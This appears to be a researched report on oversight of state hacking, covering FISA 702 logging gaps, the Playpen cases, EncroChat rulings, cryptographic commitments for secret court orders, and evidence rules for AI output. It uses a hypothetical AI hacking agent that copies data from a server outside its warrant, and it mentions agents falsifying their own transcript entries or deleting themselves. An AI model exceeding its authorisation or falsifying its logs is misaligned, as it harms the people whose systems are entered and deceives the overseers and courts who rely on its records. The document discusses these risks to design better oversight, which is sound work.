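The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General confirmed that staff had run searches the log did not count, but nobody knows how many. The Justice Department's lawyers thought that most, though not necessarily all, would have met the legal standard, because each one only narrowed an earlier search. That reasoning is plausible for searches about the foreign target but less convincing for searches about Americans, because the law requires staff to justify singling out an American separately.

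Only part of the record of the court's role is public. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court issued its main ruling from that period, the *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), on 18 March 2025, and the government released a redacted version that September. The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter limits on the programme, says a court opinion from that month revealed systematic violations. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), declassified material from 2025 also describes the filter and the FBI's decision to turn it off.

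The missing records affect the official statistics. The FBI reported 5,518 searches for Americans in the year to November 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) gives 7,413 for the following year, from a bureau letter to Congress. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that both totals are incomplete and the true numbers are unknown. The article is right about this, and the 98.6 percent compliance rate has the same weakness because it covers only recorded searches. The gap prevents an auditor from ruling out that staff misused the filter, but it does not show that they did.

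A hacking unit could make the same mistake if its harness logged every use of "login" but not of a "resume session" function that reached the same machine. The rule should cover anything that sends a command to a target, whatever the software calls it. An overseer could then compare the number of logged actions with the number of connections captured by a separate network recorder.

The FBI also keeps no record of sensitive searches that its deputy director refuses to approve. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General recommended recording these refusals and suggested that a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI objected that this would take extra resources without further protecting Americans' privacy. But without a record of refusals, an overseer can't tell whether the deputy director applies the same standard each time.

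### The 2026 ruling and the law's present status

The problem with filters continued after 2025. Savage and Barnes (2026) reported in April that the court had found a filtering problem in its latest annual review. The American Prospect (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that the ruling required intelligence agencies to redesign their filter tools so that the tools follow the rules on searches for Americans.

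Senator Ron Wyden (2026) wrote in a letter to colleagues on 3 June that the court's opinion of 17 March described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The opinion was still secret, so the public could not judge that description or learn how many searches the tools had not recorded.

Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026, but existing court authorisations continue until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The old rules still apply to those authorisations, and the court still supervises them. The separate duty to audit every labelled search was due to end by 20 April 2026, though the FBI had said it would keep working with the Justice Department to review all such searches.

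Collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). As of 20 November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress took office, while Wyden and privacy groups opposed renewal without major reforms. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the existing authorisations expire.

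## Showing secret records to overseers and courts

A US inspector general can usually demand the raw log entries for an operation like Order 17, but a defendant may receive only a summary that the government wrote.

### Who may demand a log

The Inspector General Act gives federal inspectors general access to all their agencies' records. From 2010, the FBI withheld some files, including wiretap and grand jury material, from the Justice Department's inspector general, arguing that other laws barred their release. Congress settled the dispute in the inspector general's favour in 2016.

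Some agency heads can still stop an inquiry. The secretary of defense may prohibit the department's inspector general from starting or finishing an investigation that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if the secretary considers this necessary for national security. The inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary then has another 30 days to give reasons. The CIA's director has a similar power but must explain its use to the intelligence committees within seven days. An inquiry into ECHOTRIBBLE would almost certainly require access to operational plans. The Army has its own inspector general, but that officer works under the Army's leaders.

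Congressional committees can request documents, issue subpoenas and cut an agency's budget. In practice, the armed services committees mostly receive notices and briefings, such as the quarterly summary sheet on military cyber operations. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may at first inform only eight congressional leaders instead of the full intelligence committees.

A committee can get raw records if it insists. For the Senate study of CIA interrogations, staff had access to more than six million pages on a computer network in a building that the CIA controlled. In 2014, the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly entered the staff's part of the network.

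The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees state surveillance and hacking, has one of the strongest rights of access. Agencies must hand over any documents the Commissioner requires and provide access to their systems. Inspectors usually visit an agency and check a sample of its warrants and supporting records, but they can miss a problem that nobody points out. In 2019, MI5, the domestic security service, told the Commissioner about serious failures in how it stored and deleted data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held some data unlawfully since late 2014.

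In a US criminal case, prosecutors must let the defence inspect items that are "material to preparing the defense". If an item is classified, the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) lets prosecutors ask the judge, without the defence present, for permission to withhold it or replace it with a summary, so the defence can't effectively argue against a request it hasn't seen. In *United States v. Lemma*, an espionage case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the defendant was not entitled to a debate with prosecutors over what the government could withhold, because that would defeat the purpose of the rules.

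| Who asks | What they may demand | What they usually get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspector general | All the agency's records | Raw records on request | Some agency heads can stop the inquiry |
| Congressional committee | Any relevant information | Briefings and summaries | Agencies can delay or resist |
| UK Commissioner | Documents and access to systems | A sample of raw records | Inspectors must know where to look |
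| US defence counsel | Items material to the defence | Selected records or a summary | A judge can approve withholding in private |

### Why agencies and defendants disagree

Agencies have good reasons to resist disclosing full logs. A full log can reveal an unrepaired software flaw, which the software's owners could then fix. It may also expose a company or foreign service that supplied the tool, and partners who expect exposure may stop helping. The government made both arguments in the litigation over Playpen, a child abuse website that the FBI took over in 2015. It added that suspects could use the disclosed code to avoid detection.

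Defendants and overseers answer that they can't use a summary written by the operator to check what the operator did. If the police summarised Order 17 as "the agent entered the authorised server and copied 4,112 messages", the defence would have no reason to ask about server B. The summary's author might believe it, because the officer's approval screen hadn't named server B either.

A court can issue a protective order that lets the defence's experts see secret code if they promise not to share it. Garcha (2018) proposes that judges examine such code in closed hearings with the help of experts they appoint. This would give judges a source of technical advice other than the agency. But a closed hearing without the defence excludes the people who know which alternative explanations to look for.

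### The Playpen cases

In February 2015, the FBI seized Playpen, a site on the anonymous Tor network, and kept it running from a government building for almost two weeks. During that time, the FBI used what it called a network investigative technique (NIT) on visitors' computers. An exploit got into each computer through a flaw in the Tor browser, and a second piece of code then sent the FBI the computer's real internet address and six other items, such as its operating system and user name. KSL's *Child porn case dropped as US refuses to show software code* reports that prosecutors charged at least 137 people.

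Several defendants asked for the complete code. Jay Michaud's lawyers wanted it partly to check that the FBI had stayed within its warrant, according to the news site Motherboard. In February 2016, Judge Robert Bryan ordered the FBI to give it to them under a protective order. The FBI refused, and Bryan excluded the evidence gathered with the tool, as Threatpost's *Judge Tosses Evidence Gathered by FBI’s Tor Exploit* reported. In March 2017, prosecutors asked to drop the case, writing that the government had "no choice but to seek dismissal", according to Wired's *The Feds Would Rather Drop a Child Porn Case* (2017). They asked for a dismissal that would let them bring new charges later, perhaps once the code was no longer secret.

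In *United States v. Matish* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia reached the opposite result in a case involving the same tool. The defence received both the code that collected the data and a recording of the traffic between Edward Matish's computer and the FBI, but not the exploit. His lawyers argued that the exploit might have weakened the computer's security and let someone else plant illegal images there.

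The judge called this speculation. An FBI agent, Daniel Alfin, had run the tool on his own computer and found no effect on its security settings. The defence's experts could have tested Matish's computer but hadn't. Alfin had not examined the exploit's code, but he compared the exploit to a defect in a lock, which lets someone in without producing any information itself. The judge accepted this and decided that inspecting the exploit privately would not help the court. Even if the code had been material, the judge would have let the government withhold it to protect police methods.

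It was fair to criticize the experts, because they had access to the computer and could have looked for signs of tampering. But finding none would not have ruled out tampering if an exploit could work without leaving traces, a possibility that came up in a third case.

David Tippens also appeared before Judge Bryan. By then the government had classified the code. After a private hearing, Bryan found the code material to the defence but not "relevant and helpful", the stricter test for classified evidence, so the government could withhold it. Tippens's lawyers argued that a Firefox update might already have repaired the flaw, which would have removed the reason for secrecy. Bryan replied that a court had no power to declassify the code.

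At the trial in March 2017, the government questioned an FBI agent about whether anyone had tampered with the computer's timestamps. Tippens then offered documents, apparently from WikiLeaks, about the government's ability to hack a computer without leaving a trace. Anyone could read them online, but the government objected that they were still classified, and Bryan excluded them.

Bryan then dismissed two of the three charges. He explained in *United States v. Tippens* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2017) that the government had relied on the timestamps while withholding material that Tippens could have used to challenge them. He also wrote that the government "may have misstated" how the code related to Tippens's argument. His earlier ruling on disclosure had relied partly on what the government told him, so the possible error had affected that ruling.

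| Case | What the defence received | Ruling on the hacking tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud | Not the full code, despite an order | Evidence excluded | Prosecutors dropped the case |
| Matish | Data-collecting code and network traffic | Exploit not material | Government could still use the evidence |
| Tippens | Parts of the code | Full code withheld as classified | Two charges dismissed; conviction for possession upheld |

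In *United States v. Tippens* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit affirmed the remaining conviction. The same court had been stricter in *United States v. Sedaghaty* (2013), where it ordered a new trial partly because the trial judge had approved an inadequate summary in place of classified material that would have helped the defence.

These outcomes give agencies a reason to keep their best tools out of criminal cases. RAND's *The Future of Cyber Investigations at the FBI Is Unclear* (2016) suggested that the Michaud ruling could affect the FBI's balance between law enforcement and intelligence gathering. If the FBI chose intelligence gathering, defence lawyers would not normally ask to see the code.

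Alfin's test would be much less persuasive as evidence about an AI agent. The Playpen tool ran the same instructions on every computer, so a test on one machine was reasonable evidence of what it did on another. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, so a clean run on an officer's laptop would not show that agent 3 had not changed server B's security settings. The defence would need the trace from the actual operation.

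If the harness stored exploit code separately from the action log, the defence could see every action without learning how the exploit worked. A log entry could read "used exploit 5 on server B" and include a hash of the exploit's code. This becomes harder when the agent writes its own exploit, because the code appears throughout the trace. Someone would have to remove it by hand, and the defence would have to trust that they had removed nothing else.

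### Whether Dutch judges examine hacking tools

The Dutch justice minister was right that a judge may examine a hacking tool without mentioning it in the judgment. But a defendant or researcher can't check an examination that left no written record, and the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid itself calls the possibility of judicial review essential. If judges used one sentence in each judgment to name the tool and say whether they had considered its reliability, it would be clear within a year or two whether they examine these tools.

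The police complained to Inspectie JenV that the draft of its 2020 inspection report gave an incomplete account of what can happen when a judge finds a mistake. They cited article 359a of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which allows the judge to reduce the sentence, exclude the evidence or bar the prosecution. The police also asked the inspectorate to delete a footnote that referred to a confidential internal document, and it did. The deletion changed no finding, but the report no longer refers readers to the evidence behind one of them.

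Dutch judges have even less to examine when another country does the hacking. In 2020, French police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and shared the messages with other countries, but France kept the method secret. In June 2023, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that Dutch judges should generally accept that the French operation was lawful and its results reliable. The ruling made an exception for cases with concrete signs that the results were unreliable, but a defendant who can't see the method will struggle to find such signs.

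In April 2024, in a German case about the same hack, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that courts must exclude evidence if defendants can't comment on it effectively and it is likely to dominate the findings of fact. The ruling doesn't give the defence a right to see the exploit, but it makes a usable log more valuable to prosecutors, because the defence can comment on the log instead.

### Proving compliance without revealing the order

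Cryptography can be used to check some facts about a secret order without disclosing it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for US court orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data. Judges often seal these orders, keeping them secret for a time, and may then forget to unseal them. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had proposed publishing a cover sheet with basic facts about each sealed order. The system aims to give the public more assurance than the cover sheets would, while revealing less.

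Their system starts with a commitment, a short value that fixes a piece of text without revealing it. In Order 17, the judge would take the text m₁, "server A", add a secret random number ω₁ to prevent guessing, and publish

c₁ = H(m₁ ‖ ω₁)

on a public record that nobody can edit. The judge can later reveal m₁ and ω₁, and anyone can check that they produce c₁. In the original design, the judge must also publish the date when the seal expires, so that the public knows when to ask for the order.

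The police unit would do the same for each action. When agent 3 reads a file on server A, the unit publishes c₂ = H(m₂ ‖ ω₂), where m₂ is the machine it entered. The two commitments look unrelated because their random numbers differ. The unit therefore adds a zero-knowledge argument, a short piece of data that convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. The statement here is that the unit knows values for which

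c₁ = H(m₁ ‖ ω₁) ∧ c₂ = H(m₂ ‖ ω₂) ∧ m₁ = m₂

To make the argument, the unit's software turns these three conditions into a long series of arithmetic steps and proves that it has secret inputs that satisfy all of them. The unit needs ω₁ for this, so the judge includes it in the secret order. The public record shows that the unit entered the machine named in the order, but not which machine it was.

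For the copying from server B, m₂ would be "server B", so the last condition would fail. The unit could not produce a valid argument, and anyone who checked would see that it was missing.

Even a valid argument reveals which order the action belonged to. If that must stay secret, the unit can prove that m₂ matches one of a larger set of orders, such as all those from the past month. This works better for a large court system than for a small hacking unit. The Dutch team had only 31 cases in 2022, so a set of its orders would be too small to hide the right one well. The court could enlarge the set with commitments to blank orders, which no real action could match.

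Frankle and colleagues implemented tests only for equality. Checking that an action fell between 1 and 10 March would need a "less than" test, which they suggest as an extension.

The method they used also requires someone to create a pair of public keys, one for making arguments and one for checking them, from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could make false statements pass the check. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions create the keys together, so that the keys are sound as long as at least one institution destroys its share of the secret numbers. For state hacking, an inspectorate and a court should take part alongside the agency.

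### Counting secret orders

The same system can publish totals without collecting every court's figures in one place. Suppose one judge has issued seven hacking orders and another four. Each judge splits their number into three parts that add up to it and sends one part to each of three appeal courts.

| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 52 | −31 | −14 | 7 |
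| Second judge | −20 | 41 | −17 | 4 |
| Sum | 32 | 10 | −31 | 11 |

Each court publishes only its sum, and the three sums add up to 11. A real system chooses the parts so that any two of them reveal nothing about the judge's number. Frankle and colleagues' design uses the twelve regional appeal courts, and a judge's number stays secret as long as one of the twelve is honest and secure. The design can also be used to compute other statistics, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders, though these take much longer.

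### What the proofs cost

Frankle and colleagues measured the arguments on one 16-core computer. Each argument was 287 bytes, not counting the commitments it referred to.

| Statement | Size of checking key | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| The unit can open its commitment | 10.6 KB | A few milliseconds |
| Two commitments have the same content | 20.8 KB | A few milliseconds |
| The content matches one of 100 others | 1.0 MB | 40 milliseconds |
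| The content matches one of 1,000 others | 10.2 MB | 338 milliseconds |

Making an argument took longer, from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and required keys of hundreds of megabytes. Adding up figures from 1,000 simulated judges took less than 20 seconds once the appeal courts had their parts.

A couple of minutes adds little delay to a court order that takes days to arrange, but it would be far too slow for every action of a hacking agent. At three seconds per argument, covering the five million daily actions of 1,000 agents would take about 174 such computers running all day. Newer software is faster, but it would make more sense to prove one statement about a whole run, such as that every machine in its log appears in the court order.

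Two of the same researchers, Goldwasser and Park, had proposed a related scheme in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) for courts that interpret surveillance law in secret. Frankle and colleagues list the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court as another possible user of their own scheme. In 2021, Matthew Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer designed a system in which police could decrypt a message only after leaving a public, verifiable trace of their request. No court or hacking agency is publicly known to use any of these systems.

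### What a proof leaves untested

The unit could break into server B but publish a commitment to a record that says "server A". The argument would still be valid even though the record was false. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology alone can ensure that a log matches real events.

Their system partly solves this for data requests because the police and the company both see each request. If the police asked for more than they had recorded, the company would know and could tell the judge. If the two colluded, they could post false but consistent records, and the researchers leave that case to the courts.

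State hacking has no such second party to contradict the unit's commitment, because the dental clinic doesn't know that anyone entered its server. The inspectorate could fill the company's role by running a second recorder that publishes its own commitment for each connection. The unit would then have to prove that its log matched the recorder's, which is a much stronger claim than that its own account matched the order.

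A valid argument also doesn't show that the order was justified. The judge may have relied on a false police statement, or the order may have been far too broad. The agency could easily prove that almost any action complied with an order that covered "any server with relevant messages". Overseers would still have to read some orders and logs in full, but the commitments would stop the agency from preparing different versions after being asked for them.

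### Getting a log accepted in court

A party that offers a log in a US federal court must first authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Since December 2017, two rules have let a qualified person do this with a written certificate instead of testifying. Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated, if the certificate shows that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copied data, and the certificate normally shows that the copy and the original have the same hash. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to object.

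For Order 17, the prosecution would probably have a technician certify under Rule 902(13) how the harness records each tool call, and under Rule 902(14) that the file in court matches the one on the logging machine. Neither certificate would prove that the harness had recorded everything. The official note to Rule 902(13) says that the opponent may still object that the information is unreliable.

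The certificate's value depends on how much its signer knows about the system. Someone who only exported the file may know nothing about how the harness handles rejected tool calls. If a supplier ran the harness, as with the Dutch police's "black box" tool, perhaps nobody in the police could honestly certify its accuracy.

The prosecution should also be able to show the chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence and when. In the Matish case, the defence challenged this chain because the FBI's tool had sent its results over the internet without encryption. The judge rejected the challenge because the transfer had taken about one second and the defence had no evidence of tampering. An agent's log may sit on a unit's machine for months, and the prosecution could not then argue that there was too little time to tamper with it. A hash that an outside witness received on the night of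 the operation would help show that the log had not been altered since.

### Proposed rules for AI evidence

Authentication doesn't establish that an AI system's conclusions are sound. If an expert witness relies on AI, Rule 702 already requires the expert to show that the method is reliable. But a police officer with no technical knowledge might present the system's answer instead. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the expert standard to that answer.

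The proposed rule has stalled. The judiciary's evidence committee voted 8–1 to publish a draft in 2025, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" evidence was too broad. The committee met in May, revised the draft to cover only "artificial intelligence", and decided to study it further without publishing it again, according to its chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the committee scheduled a symposium for October on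 whether the rule was needed.

The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its output. Under the proposed note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A hacking unit with a complete trace would meet this test much more easily than one whose agent had deleted itself.

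The rule would probably not cover most of the harness's log. An entry that records a command and its time is not an opinion, so no expert would have to give it. The rule would matter for conclusions that an AI model had drawn from the evidence.

| What the prosecution offers | What it would have to show |
|---|---|
| The harness's entry for the copying | The harness records commands accurately |
| A copy of the log file | The copy matches the original |
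| Agent 3's note that server B belongs to the suspect | The agent's method of identifying owners is reliable |
| A timeline that an AI model built from the log | The model's analysis is reliable, with links to the raw entries |

Another proposal, from Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School, is to treat an AI system's statements as hearsay, according to *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). The hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating what another person said, but courts could still admit the AI's statements under exceptions. The committee took the opposite view in May, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's approach would suit an agent's notes fairly well, since a reviewer can't rely on the agent to explain them later.

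The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for evidence fabricated with generative AI, including text. A party who claimed that a log was fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering the log would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine, a higher standard than usual. Only fifteen judges in a national survey had dealt with such a dispute, so the committee sees no urgent need for the rule. For a hacking agent's log, though, the challenge would be plausible, because OpenAI's agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. A defendant would still need evidence of falsification in the case at hand, and might find it only by comparing the unit's log with a second record outside the unit's control.
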